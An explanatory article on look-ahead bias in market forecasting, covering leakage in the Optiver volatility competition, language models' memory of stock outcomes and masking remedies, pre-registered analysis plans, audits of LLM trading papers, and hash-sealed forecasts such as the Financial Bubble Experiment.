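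Optiver replaced the stocks' names with numbers and rescaled their prices to values near 1. It also shuffled the time windows, although each window's number referred to the same real period for every stock, according to an adapted copy of its introductory notebook. Volatility usually changes gradually, so an entrant who knew the order of the windows could help predict a period's volatility by looking at the market just after it.

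One entrant, michaelpoluektov, in *Optiver Realized Volatility Prediction model*, describes how to recover the order. The method starts from the tick, the smallest amount by which a price can change. If the tick is one cent and the smallest gap between rescaled prices is 0.00005, the stock was trading at about 0.01/0.00005, or 200 dollars. Doing this for every stock gives a list of real prices at the start and end of each window. For two windows $u$ and $v$, the entrant then computed

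$$d(u,v)=\sqrt{\sum_i\left(P_i^{\text{end}}(u)-P_i^{\text{start}}(v)\right)^2},$$

where $P_i$ is the price of stock $i$. Prices move in small steps, so this distance is short when $v$ soon follows $u$. The last step was to find a short route that visits every window once, which the entrant approximated by considering only the six nearest neighbours of each window. The route gave the windows in chronological order.

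michaelpoluektov's entry, which used the recovered order, came seventh with a typical percentage error of 0.200. A second model by the same entrant, which could work in real trading, had an error of 0.230. The models may differ in other ways, so the recovered order may not explain the whole gap. The entrant, then a first-year student working on a first data-science project, warns that the high-scoring version has little practical use.

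The evidence about the winner is second-hand. *Optiver Realized Volatility Prediction*, Chris Richard Miles's write-up of the entry that came 91st, reports that the winner also used tick sizes to recover the order. Miles did not do this but used a milder form of look-ahead. Optiver supplied all the windows in one batch, so Miles could calculate averages over the whole period, including windows later than the one being predicted.

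Optiver had disguised each stock separately, and the entrants undid the disguise by combining data from about 100 stocks. Coarser rounding might have hidden the ticks, but it would also have blurred the data that entrants needed for an honest forecast. If Optiver had released one window at a time and collected each forecast before releasing the next, knowing the order of the windows would have been useless.

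### How a language model comes to know the outcome

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. If that text runs to the end of 2023, it includes news from July 2020 and later articles about how share prices reacted. A backtest in which the model is given a headline from 2020 and predicts whether the stock will rise may therefore be testing the model's memory.

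Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, devised a way to measure this. They give the model only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Their measure of recall is the total probability that it assigns to the two directions:

$$L=P_{\text{up}}+P_{\text{down}}.$$

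In July 2020 Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. Meta's Llama 3.3 assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "up" for that day, in response to a prompt that did not mention the loan. The model's average recall was well above zero for the years covered by its training text, which ended in December 2023, and almost zero for 2024.

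A high $L$ shows that the model believes it knows the outcome, which is different from showing that this belief affects its forecasts. To test for that, Gao and colleagues estimate

$$Y=a+bF+cL+d\,(F\times L)+e,$$

where $F$ is the model's forecast from a headline and $Y$ is the next day's return. A positive $d$ means that forecasts are more accurate where recall is stronger. During the training years, a one-step improvement in the forecast, such as from neutral to good, went with a 0.21% higher return. Raising $L$ by one standard deviation added 0.067 percentage points, about a third as much again. They found a smaller effect of the same kind when the model used earnings calls to forecast companies' investment spending.

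A positive $d$ could also arise because the days a model recalls best are probably days of big, widely reported news, when the headline alone might predict returns better. Gao and colleagues point out that the effect disappeared in 2024, but by then $L$ was close to zero for nearly every stock, which left little variation to estimate the effect from. They have better evidence that the memory is real, because the answers to the date-only question predicted returns on their own, with a t-statistic of 3.53. The method also needs the model's probabilities for each answer, and some commercial services return only text.

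A model's memory is less of a problem when the inputs are hard to recognize. In *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, Izadyar (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o about 175,000 economic announcements without their dates and asked whether each would strengthen or weaken a currency. A strategy built on the answers had a Sharpe ratio above 0.7. When Izadyar asked the model to name the year of each announcement, 5.6% of its guesses were right, not far above the 3.4% expected from random guessing among 29 years.

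Izadyar also compared GPT-4o with an older model, GPT-3.5, whose training text ended two years earlier. If the strategy relied on memory, the older model should have fallen behind during those two years, but its results were not significantly worse. Two years is a short period for detecting such a difference.

### The cost of masking

The simplest remedy is to remove identifying details before giving the text to the model. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced company names and well-known products in headlines with "Blahblahblah". GPT-3.5 then classified each headline as good or bad for the stock, and a simulated strategy bought on good news and sold on bad. The study measured the strategy's average daily returns before costs.

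| News source and period | Original headlines | Masked headlines | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web headlines, before the training cutoff | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, before the cutoff | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Web headlines, after the cutoff | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, after the cutoff | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Before the cutoff, headlines with company names masked did better than the originals, even though memory of the outcomes should have helped the originals. Glasserman and Lin concluded that the model's general knowledge about a company interfered with its assessment of the news, which they called a distraction effect. One headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 rated this as bad for Allergan when the name was shown and good when it was masked. Allergan's stock rose by 6% at first and fell by 15%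 when the deal collapsed six months later, so the bad rating may reflect the later collapse.

The masking was light. One headline became "'Halo Infinite' delayed, will not debut with new Blahblahblah", which a reader of games news could trace to Microsoft. Some look-ahead bias may therefore have remained in the masked results too, and the comparison cannot measure how much.

More thorough masking removes information that a forecaster needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company that lays off 10,000 workers. The layoffs are a bad sign at a struggling retailer but may be a sign of discipline at a profitable technology firm. After masking, both announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees".

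To measure the loss, they had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of company conference calls and estimate the chance that each company's credit rating would fall within a year. The calls took place after the model's training cutoff, so it could not have memorized what followed. Estimates from the full text were clearly better than those from masked text, which added nothing significant to a regression that already included the full-text estimates. Restoring either the numbers or the names of companies and people recovered much of the lost accuracy, but restoring places recovered little.

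Part of the loss arose because masking removed the evidence or led the model to cite different evidence. A larger part, close to 60%, arose because the model read the same passage differently when masking hid the company's identity.

A fall in performance after masking is therefore poor evidence that the original result depended on memory. Wu and colleagues found little sign of look-ahead in this task even before the cutoff, so masking the transcripts would have reduced accuracy while removing hardly any bias. Their result also conflicts with Glasserman and Lin's. Text length cannot explain the difference, because models also performed better with the full text when it was a short headline. It is more likely that the results differ because Wu and colleagues used newer models and masked far more than company names.

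### Models without later knowledge

Another approach is to train a model only on text from before the test. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, built twelve small models whose training text ended in successive years from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler collected them. A page collected in 2015 might have been written in the 1990s, which does no harm, but it cannot describe events after 2015.

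The models also needed example questions and answers to learn to follow instructions. A modern language model wrote these examples, which could have reintroduced knowledge from later years. Yan and colleagues therefore required each example to use only words from a source document of the right year, plus a fixed list of connecting words. A script rejected any example that broke this rule.

The test used about 61,000 headlines from 2014 to 2024. When each year's headlines were scored by the model whose training text ended the year before, the resulting strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. When the 2024 model scored all of them, the ratio was 3.65. Most of the performance in this test therefore did not depend on look-ahead, although the part that did was statistically significant. A one-standard-deviation change in the gap between the two models' scores for a headline predicted a 0.26-percentage-point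 change in the next day's return.

The 2024 model might also be slightly better at reading, since it scored 41.8 on general language tests against 39.4 for the 2013 model. Yan and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely, partly because a larger family of date-limited models performed consistently across most years. Each of their models has 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and took about 2,000 hours of processor time to train. Training a leading model this way for every test year would be prohibitively expensive, and there is much less old text to train it on.

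Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs*, try to get the same result from an existing large model. They train one small model on the text to be forgotten and another on text to be kept. If these assign a word the probabilities $p$ and $q$, and the large model assigns it $P$, the adjusted probability is proportional to

$$P\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{\alpha},$$

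where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Words typical of the forbidden text become less likely. The method significantly reduced recall of company takeovers that Google's Gemma had memorized. It is cheap, but it can misfire when the small models expect an answer in a different format from the large one, and a backtest would need some assurance that no other knowledge of the period remained.

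Testing on events after the training cutoff avoids all of these difficulties, provided that the developer has stated the cutoff correctly and the model cannot search the web. But such tests are slow. Halving the standard error of a Sharpe ratio estimated from one year of returns requires four years of returns, and by then most users will have moved on to newer models. Live contests between trading agents are slow for the same reason.

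### The OLIVIA study

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, which Amir Dehkordi and five colleagues published in November 2026, combines masking with a locked test period. They asked whether models that read company news before the US market opens can predict how S&P 500 stocks will move. Their procedure, OLIVIA, is named after the initials of six safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | What the study did |
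|---|---|---|
| One-time unblinding | Repeated looks at the test period | Locked the 2026 prices until the plan was final, and logged every access |
| Look-ahead-free states | Inputs that were not yet public | Recorded when each input became known, and cut off the news at 9:15 a.m. |
| Identity masking | Memory of a company's fortunes | Removed names, dates and price moves, and measured how often models still identified the company |
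| Validation-only selection | Choosing models or settings on the test data | Used July–September 2025 to search and October–December 2025 to confirm |
| Immutable plan | Changing hypotheses after the results | Fixed the plan and code with a cryptographic hash, and put later changes in a dated log |
| Audit trail | Unreported trials | Logged every variant and used the count in the deflated Sharpe ratio |

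The study's main score is the daily information coefficient. Each day, the researchers rank the stocks by the model's forecast and again by how far they actually moved, relative to the market and their sector. The correlation between the two rankings, $\rho$, is 1 if the orders match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The reported figure is its average over $T$ days:

$$\overline{IC}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho\,(\text{forecasts}_t,\ \text{moves}_t).$$

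Even a value of 0.05 can be valuable to an investor who trades many stocks every day, if it lasts and costs are low.

Dehkordi and colleagues trained their main model, Laya-Fin, on news and returns from July 2024 to June 2025. It scored 0.055 and then 0.065 in the two validation quarters, but 0.020 in the locked period from January to July 2026. The t-statistics for the last two figures, 3.6 and 1.7, imply standard errors of about 0.018 and 0.012, so the fall is roughly two standard errors. Some fall was likely anyway, because the team had picked Laya-Fin for having the highest validation score among the eligible candidates. The test result is compatible with both no skill and a coefficient of 0.04.

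A later search showed that strong results on the validation quarters were a poor guide to results on the test data. After opening the test data, the team examined 75 combinations of model and market condition to see whether a forecast predicted price moves during the trading day. Eight passed a strict rule on both validation quarters, and strategies based on them had Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 in those quarters before costs. On the test data, five of the eight effects changed sign and all the strategies lost money after costs.

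Three commercial models kept more of their signal than Laya-Fin did, but in a form no one could use. The table compares Dehkordi and colleagues' strongest validated model with Laya, its untrained starting point, and with one commercial model, d1-ultra.

| | Laya-Fin | Laya | d1-ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, October–December 2025 | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.097 |
| Test, January–July 2026 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.039 |
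| Test, move from previous close to open | 0.015 | 0.037 | 0.074 |
| Test, move from open to close | 0.010 | −0.017 | −0.001 |

The readings from d1-ultra matched the overnight move but were unrelated to the move after the open, when someone acting on them could first trade at the official price. Premarket trading starts at 4 a.m., so some of the overnight move had already happened when the model processed the news at 9:15.

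The masking did not reliably conceal the companies. For each of 400 masked news summaries, the researchers gave each model four companies of similar size from the same sector and asked which one the news was about. Guessing from how much news each company usually gets would be right 28% of the time. The commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time, and Laya 32%. The masked text still contained sales and earnings figures, because those were the news, and such figures can identify a company. Under the plan, a model could be used only if it identified no more than 40% of the companies. All six commercial finalists exceeded that limit. Before opening the test data, the team decided to keep three of them and report that they had failed.

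A model can recognize a company without remembering what its stock did, so recognition alone does not prove that d1-ultra's results were inflated. When the researchers restored the names for 5,923 test cases, its coefficient barely changed, from 0.026 to 0.029. This does not rule out inflation, because d1-ultra could already identify about three-quarters of the companies through the masking, and any memory could have helped it in both versions. Laya offers somewhat better evidence, because it hardly recognized the companies and still matched the overnight move better than the later one. All of these models came out after the test period ended, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that the training text covered that period.

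The researchers' own blinding also rests on trust. They wrote the plan on 24 October 2026, twelve weeks after the test period ended on 31 July, and by then anyone could look up the prices. Their lock, like Zhang's, covered only their own copy of the data, and they operated it themselves. Five of the six had written an earlier study of how stocks react to news, using data that ran into 2026.

The disappointing result makes deliberate peeking unlikely. Two of the authors work for the company that sells the news feed, yet none of the planned strategies came close to passing the deflated Sharpe ratio test after costs (the highest value was 0.024). A success under the same lock would need more outside confirmation.

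Dehkordi and colleagues have planned a test that depends less on trust. On 29 October they registered seven hypotheses about news published from 22 October onward, to be tested on at least three months of data. The first week of that period had already passed, but all the models had been released before the period began, so their training text cannot contain its outcomes. The researchers had not yet run the test when they published the paper.

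## Pre-registered analysis plans

The seven hypotheses that Dehkordi and colleagues registered in October 2026 are an example of pre-registration. Some registrations contain little more than a question and a main outcome. A pre-analysis plan also sets out how the researchers will prepare the data, which tests they will run and what they will report. Burlig (2018), in *Improving transparency in observational social science research*, adds that a plan is credible only if a registry stores and dates it before the researcher can access the data.

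In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. Under the *Registered Reports guidelines for reviewers and authors* of the Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance, reviewers first assess the question, the hypotheses and the methods. The authors collect their data only after the reviewers approve and the journal gives an in-principle acceptance. They cannot change the hypotheses afterwards, and they must report every planned analysis and label any others as exploratory. If they withdraw the paper, the journal publishes a notice with their names and the reason.

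A registry entry leaves a record of a study even if its authors later abandon it. A pre-analysis plan also stops them from changing the method when they dislike the result, and a registered report gives them much less reason to want a particular result.

### What a plan has to settle

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether stocks that have recently done well go on to beat stocks that have recently done badly. A complete plan might include the following choices.

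| Item | Example of a definite choice | What the researcher could do if the plan omitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | The 1,000 largest US-listed companies at each month's end, including any that later fail | Drop small or bankrupt companies that hurt the result |
| Dates | January 2027 to December 2036 | Start after a bad year |
| Data version | One supplier's file, downloaded on a stated day | Switch to a revised file that gives a better answer |
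| Signal | Return over the past 12 months | Try three and six months as well |
| Portfolio rule | Buy the top tenth and bet against the bottom tenth, with equal amounts in each stock, for one month | Try other cutoffs, weights and holding periods |
| Costs | 0.1% of each trade, plus fees for borrowing stock | Assume cheaper trading once the profit looks thin |
| Test statistic | Annual Sharpe ratio after costs | Report the share of profitable months instead |
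| Number of tests | One | Run several and report the best |
| Failure rule | If the ratio is not significantly above zero at the 5% level, report that the prediction failed | Call a weak result promising |

Suppose a pre-registered plan consisted of one sentence: "Stocks that have recently done well will outperform those that have recently done badly." "Recently" could mean three, six or twelve months. The researcher could hold the stocks for one month or three, compare the top and bottom tenths or the top and bottom fifths, weight the stocks equally or by company size, and include all companies or only large ones. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 analyses, all of which would comply with the plan. If the signal were worthless and the 48 tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass at the 5% level would be $1-0.95^{48}$, or 91%. The tests overlap heavily, so the real chance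 is lower, but even if they were equivalent to only ten independent tests, it would be 40%.

In *The Scientific Outlook in Financial Economics*, Harvey (2017) gives a more extreme example. He told a research assistant to sort US stocks by the first, second or third letter of their ticker symbols and find the best pair of portfolios, one to buy and one to bet against. There were 3,160 possible pairs. Two sample periods, two ways of weighting the stocks and two rebalancing schedules raised the number of choices to 25,280. The best choice had a t-statistic of 3.23, which is about what the best of 1,000 independent worthless portfolios would reach. A plan to test whether ticker letters predict returns, with no further detail, would have permitted all 25,280 choices.

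Some choices can bias a result even if the researcher tries only one option. Harvey's assistant had to decide how to treat the final returns of companies that left the stock exchange, and picked one method without testing the others. Harvey cites the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who argue that the untried methods should count too, because the researcher might have chosen differently if the data had looked different. If researchers write down their choice before anyone has seen the data, it cannot depend on what the data look like.

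### One registered test and the best of many

A researcher who fixes a single strategy in advance can use a lower statistical bar than one who reports the winner of a search. With five years of returns, a single strategy needs an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.74 to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. To keep the same 5% risk of a false success across $N$ independent strategies, each one has to pass at the level

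$$p^*=1-0.95^{1/N}.$$

For 100 strategies, $p^*$ is about 0.0005, and the best one needs a ratio of 1.47. The advertised ratio of 1.2 lies between the two thresholds.

The lower bar is no longer justified if someone registers many plans and reports only one. A firm could register 100 plans, each for a single strategy, and publicize one that passed. If all 100 strategies were worthless and independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 99%. The plan shown to investors would be genuine, correctly dated and faithfully followed. To judge it, investors would need to find the other 99, which is possible only if the registry is public and the firm registered every plan under its own name.

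A single plan can also contain too many tests. According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, 29% of the plans in one set specified more than 20 hypotheses. Of the plans with more than five hypotheses, only 28% committed to adjusting for the number of tests.

Even one honest test may not be convincing if the hypothesis is implausible. Harvey discusses a published finding that companies with clever ticker symbols, such as Southwest Airlines' LUV, outperform the market. Its t-statistic was 2.66, which looks strong. But if a reader thinks beforehand that the odds are 49 to 1 against such an effect, the evidence changes those odds to no better than

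$$49\times e^{-2.66^2/2}\approx1.4,$$

so the chance that there is no effect is still at least 59%. A more conservative formula puts it at 84%. Pre-registration would make the t-statistic more trustworthy, but a reader would still have to weigh it against how unlikely the idea was to begin with.

### When the data already exist

Economists who register a plan before running an experiment must write it without knowing the results, because the data don't exist yet. Market researchers mostly study prices that are already public, so they could run a thousand backtests, register the most successful one and then run it again as the planned test. The timestamp would show when they wrote the plan, but not whether they had already seen the results. The OLIVIA plan had the same weakness. In *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025) call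 this a major challenge for any study of existing data.

The most convincing answer is to test on events that have not happened yet, but this can take a very long time. The Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance asks authors to plan for at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size that matters. For a one-sided test at the 5% level of a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of $S$, that takes about

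$$\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{S}\right)^2\approx\frac{6.2}{S^2}$$

years. An excellent strategy with a ratio of 1 would need about six years of new returns, and one with a ratio of 0.4 would need 39.

A quicker option is to register before someone else releases the data. The economist David Neumark did this to study the effects of the October 1996 rise in the US federal minimum wage. He sent his equations, variable definitions and list of groups to the journal *Industrial Relations* before the government released the survey data in May 1997. In 2018 Burlig knew of no other published economics paper that used non-experimental data and had a credible pre-registration.

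For a return predictor, the new release would usually contain the signal, such as answers to a business survey, while the stock prices would already be public, so the researcher could not yet have measured how the two are related. This protection is weaker if the new data resemble an older series the researcher has already tested.

The third answer relies on whoever controls access to the data. Burlig suggests that researchers register before a company or government agency grants them access, so that the dated correspondence shows that the plan came first. Researchers who buy data can attach a receipt dated after the plan. A form to fill in before downloading is not enough, because anyone can complete it. The Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance accepts studies of existing data if the authors can prove that they have not previously had access to it, for example with a letter from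 an independent gatekeeper.

Pre-registration works better for a broker's confidential client records than for ordinary stock returns. Harvey (2019) points out in *Replication in Financial Economics* that the standard databases of US stock prices and company accounts are proprietary but widely available. Most researchers who want to test a predictor on them have probably had access for years, so no gatekeeper could confirm that they had not seen the data before registering their plans.

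### Harvey's case and the objections to it

Harvey proposed these practices to finance researchers in his 2017 presidential address to the American Finance Association. He argued that editors prefer papers with significant results because they attract more citations, and that at most universities one paper in a top journal can lead to a permanent job. In his account, authors respond to these incentives by p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is significant, or by inventing a theory to fit their results.

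Harvey compared t-statistics from return-factor studies that top journals published between 1963 and 2012. About as many fell between 2.57 and 3.14 as between 2.00 and 2.57. Weaker results are normally easier to find than stronger ones, so Harvey concluded that many of the weaker ones had never been published.

Harvey first recommended that researchers settle their hypotheses, data, exclusions, tests and reporting before looking at the data. He noted that scientists in other fields increasingly post these choices online. He also recommended that finance journals and conferences accept registered reports, partly because the existing system discourages ambitious work. A young researcher has little reason to spend a year collecting data by hand if only a positive result is publishable, but a journal that accepts the proposal in advance takes on much of that risk. Harvey expected authors to still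 face unforeseen choices and asked only that they disclose them.

In 2017 the *Review of Financial Studies* invited proposals for studies of financial technology and promised to publish those it approved, whatever they found. It received 156 proposals, according to Knowledge at Wharton. *To FinTech and Beyond* (Goldstein, Jiang and Karolyi, 2019) introduces the resulting special issue. The editors mainly wanted to attract research on a neglected subject, so the number of proposals does not show how many researchers would give up the freedom to change their analysis. *EAA PhD Forum 2017 Presentation* (Bloomfield, 2017) reports that a similar trial in accounting drew 74 submissions, of which eight were accepted in principle. The *Review of Finance* now invites registered reports on its *Aims and Scope* page, which credits Harvey with the suggestion.

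The most common objections to pre-registration are that researchers need to explore their data and that plans take time. Both were among the main ones in Imai and colleagues' survey of 519 experimental economists, although 86% of respondents had pre-registered at least one study. Many also expected pre-registration to reduce creativity, and fewer than a quarter wanted their professional association to make it compulsory.

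Researchers who register a plan can still explore the data, but they must say which results they planned and which they came across, so that readers know which ones still need a test on new data. Burlig accepts that many excellent studies of public data would have gained little from a plan and opposes making one a general requirement. Bloomfield likewise says that a drawback of registered reports is that they suit only studies that authors can plan.

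The complaint about the time pre-registration takes seems weaker for trading rules than for field experiments. A field experiment may lose participants or run into local problems that force changes to the plan. A trading rule must be exact before a computer can simulate it, so most of the plan already exists as code by the time a researcher is ready to test it.

### Evidence from economics trials

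The best evidence on whether registration changes researchers' behaviour comes from randomized trials in economics. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles that 15 leading journals published between 2018 and 2021. If authors adjust their analyses to reach significance, test statistics should cluster just above the usual threshold of 1.96, so the researchers calculated what share of those between 1.46 and 2.46 were above it.

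Registration alone made no meaningful difference. The share was about two percentage points lower in registered trials, with a standard error of about three. But among registered trials, the share was about ten points lower for those with a complete plan than for those without one. The five versions of this estimate ranged from 6 to 14 points, and four were statistically significant. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that significant results were 2.1 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones among registered trials without a plan, and 1.4 times as likely among those with one.

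Researchers chose whether to write a plan, so the difference may partly reflect more careful people writing plans. The study also used loose definitions. It counted a trial as registered if the entry predated the end of the trial, by which time some researchers may have seen early data, and only 29 articles described trials registered before they began. A "complete" plan meant any analysis document, however vague, that researchers had attached to the registration by the end of the trial. Detailed plans written before the start might therefore have a larger effect than the study measured.

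These results apply only partly to market forecasting. Registration alone did so little in trials, where the data are new, that it will probably do even less for a backtest on old prices. A complete plan could matter more in finance, because trials have less p-hacking to prevent than other methods in economics. In an earlier study of instrumental variables, a method for inferring causes without an experiment, Brodeur and two colleagues estimated that significant results were 4.7 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. The estimate for the trials was 1.65. But a plan can prevent p-hacking only if its author has not yet seen the outcomes, and the study of trials did not test plans for return predictors. Even for trials, the registration rate in the *Journal of Finance* was below 5%.

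### Two audits of language-model trading papers

Pre-registration can also act as a check on studies of other people's research. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, November 2026) examined 91 papers on trading with language models, 75 of which contained a trading test. Zhang, who also built the single-use holdout software, fixed the list of papers, a ten-item coding form, the analysis script and five predictions before coding any of the papers.

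| Prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% of papers report how many strategies they tried, and fewer than 5% adjust for it | 40% reported a count or an adjusted result, and 9% an adjusted result | Failed |
| The median test lasts 12 months or less | 12 months | Passed |
| Longer tests go with lower Sharpe ratios | Rank correlation of −0.10 in 13 papers (p = 0.36) | Failed |
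| Where the model's training data may overlap the test period, most papers do not address the problem | 50 of 51 had no control for it | Passed |
| Papers that deduct trading costs report lower Sharpe ratios | Median of 1.62 in 11 papers with costs, 3.46 in two without (p = 0.10) | Failed |

The data contradicted the first of the three failed predictions, because far more papers reported a trial count than Zhang expected. The other two, about Sharpe ratios, failed because there were too few papers to test them. Under Zhang's plan, a ratio counted only if it appeared in the abstract or conclusion, and most authors put theirs elsewhere. A broader definition would have produced a larger sample, but Zhang had not registered one and so did not report it. Calculating the sample size needed, as registered reports require, might have revealed the problem earlier.

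The first result is also less encouraging than it looks. Of the 23 papers that gave a trial count without adjusting for it, 13 had counted repeated runs of the same system, which are necessary because a language model's output is random. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use an example to show how repeated runs differ from configurations. Four prompts and three memory settings make 12 configurations, and running each five times gives 60 results. A researcher who picks the configuration with the best average has chosen among 12 candidates, while one who picks the best single run has chosen from a larger set. A reader told only that there were five runs can't work out either number. When Zhang excluded the papers that had counted only repeated runs, the share that disclosed or adjusted for their search fell to 23%, still well above the prediction.

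The plan's wording was also open to interpretation. Zhang treated papers that mentioned possible overlap with the training data but did nothing about it as not having addressed the problem. A stricter reader might count only papers that never mentioned it. Since 24 of the 75 papers mentioned the problem without controlling for it, at least 26 of the 51 must not have mentioned it, so the prediction would still have narrowly passed.

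Language models coded the papers. Each answer needed a quotation of five to 30 words, and a script confirmed that every quotation appeared in the paper. This check catches invented quotations but not misread ones. A second coder recoded 18 papers without seeing the first answers. The two agreed on trading costs every time and on trial counts and data leakage in 89% of cases, though this agreement is weaker evidence if both coders tend to make the same mistakes.

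Zhang logged three changes made after coding began, including the repair of a faulty script that had made one result 100% regardless of the data. But the plan has the existing-data problem, because all 91 papers were already available and Zhang took them from a collection whose full texts were on file. Zhang recorded the plan in version-control software. The dates in such software typically come from the user's computer, so they are weaker evidence than an independent registry's dates.

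Zhang also builds and sells research tools in this field, and so has a commercial interest in showing that existing papers are poorly tested. The failed prediction about trial counts went against that interest, and Zhang published it with the codes, quotations and script so others can check the figures.

Xu and colleagues reached similar conclusions without a registered plan. They chose 18 well-known papers to cover the main types of trading system, judged each on six criteria and refined the criteria as they went. The table shows where the two audits overlap.

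| | Zhang | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trading costs | 38 of 75 papers deducted none | 7 of 14 disclosed nothing about them |
| Adjustment for the number of trials | 7 of 75 | None of 16 |
| Length of test | Median of 12 months | Under a year in 8 of 10 |
| Possible training on the test period | 30 of 75 did not discuss it | 11 of 16 disclosed nothing about it |

The audits differ most on adjustment for the number of trials, perhaps because they covered different kinds of paper. Xu and colleagues left out studies mainly about discovering trading signals, while Zhang included 11 of them. Researchers who generate hundreds of signals have the most obvious need for this adjustment. FinMem, a system that Xu and colleagues did review, used whichever risk setting earned the most during the test period. Its developers also reported five repeated runs and a significance test, but neither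 corrects for choosing the setting this way.

Neither sample is random, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Xu and colleagues' judgements are also harder to rely on because their criteria changed during the review. In addition, they write that four papers reported separate results for different market conditions, but they count six in their table. The two extra systems are FinCon and TiMi, which they describe in the text as only partly meeting this criterion.

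## Forecasts sealed in advance and the Financial Bubble Experiment

A forecaster who publishes a prediction before the event leaves a record that anyone can check, but other traders can copy the prediction, and a warning of a crash may scare investors into selling. To avoid this, the forecaster can seal the forecast by keeping the text secret and publishing only a digital fingerprint of it. When the forecaster releases the text after the event, readers can check it against the fingerprint to see whether anyone has changed it.

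### How to seal a forecast

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash. Cryptographers design these programs so that nobody can work out the file from its hash or produce two files with the same one. Sealing a forecast takes five steps:

1. Write the forecast in a file, including the asset, the dates and the rule for deciding whether it succeeded.
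2. Add a long string of random characters.
3. Compute the hash and publish it where an independent party will date it, such as in a newspaper or a public archive.
4. Publish the file after the event.
5. Let others compute the hash of the file and compare it with the published one.

The random characters prevent readers from guessing the forecast. If the file said only "Gold will fall in March", a reader could hash that sentence and a version with "rise", and see which result matched the published hash. With 128 random bits in the file, the reader would have to try about $3\times10^{38}$ versions of each sentence.

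A match proves that the file existed by the date of the timestamp and hasn't been altered since. But the forecaster may still have sealed other files, or may have guessed instead of using a model, although more elaborate cryptographic proofs can tie a forecast to a particular secret model. The forecast may also be too vague for any result to count against it.

A published hash can't guarantee that a forecast was fixed in advance if the hash function is weak. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, announced that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the winner a year ahead, and published the hash of their prediction. They then revealed that they had twelve files, each naming a different winner, all with the same hash. They made ten of the names public, including Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton.

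The trick exploited MD5, a popular hash function that researchers had broken in 2004. Each file contained a hidden image, and the three cryptographers adjusted the data in these images until the files' hashes matched. Matching two files took less than two days on the PlayStation and an ordinary computer, and they had to do this eleven times. After the election, they could have revealed the right file and thrown the rest away, and someone who examined only that file would have found no sign of the others.

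### The multiple-envelope problem

A forecaster can do the same with a sound hash program by sealing many files separately. Ten monthly calls of "up" or "down" can form $2^{10}=1{,}024$ different sequences. Suppose the forecaster seals each sequence in its own file and posts the hashes from 1,024 anonymous accounts. Ten months later, exactly one file contains ten correct calls. The forecaster opens that file, and its hash and timestamp pass every check.

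This works like the mailing-list swindle, except that nobody can read the wrong forecasts if their files stay unopened, whereas the people who received wrong forecasts in the swindle knew they existed.

A forecaster who is satisfied with eight correct calls out of ten needs far fewer files. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 56 get at least eight calls right, so a random sequence has a 5.5% chance of doing so. With twelve random sequences, the chance that at least one does this well is 49%, and with fifty it is 94%. Fund companies can do something similar by starting several funds privately and opening only the successful ones to the public.

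The remedy is for the forecaster to keep a public, numbered list of hashes and eventually open every file on it. The forecaster announces the list before making any forecasts and sets a date for opening the files. Any file still closed after that date counts as a failure. Because the hashes are numbered in order, a reader who is shown forecast 37 knows to ask about the 36 before it.

A swindler could still keep 1,024 separate lists under different names, so the list works best when the forecaster is publicly known and would find it hard to hide a second identity. A university research group meets these conditions better than an anonymous account.

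### The Financial Bubble Experiment

The physicist Didier Sornette, who directed the Financial Crisis Observatory at ETH Zurich, has led the best-known attempt to do this in finance. On 10 July 2009 his team publicly predicted a crash on the Shanghai stock exchange. According to Baez (2009), in *SSE Composite Index Bubble II*, they gave a 60% probability that it would happen between 17 and 27 July. The index fell steeply in August, after those dates. *New Scientist* called the prediction a success, but others disputed that.

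In his talk *How we can predict the next financial crisis*, Sornette (2013) said that critics had first called the fall impossible and then claimed his forecast had caused it. Sealing the next forecasts would remove the second objection.

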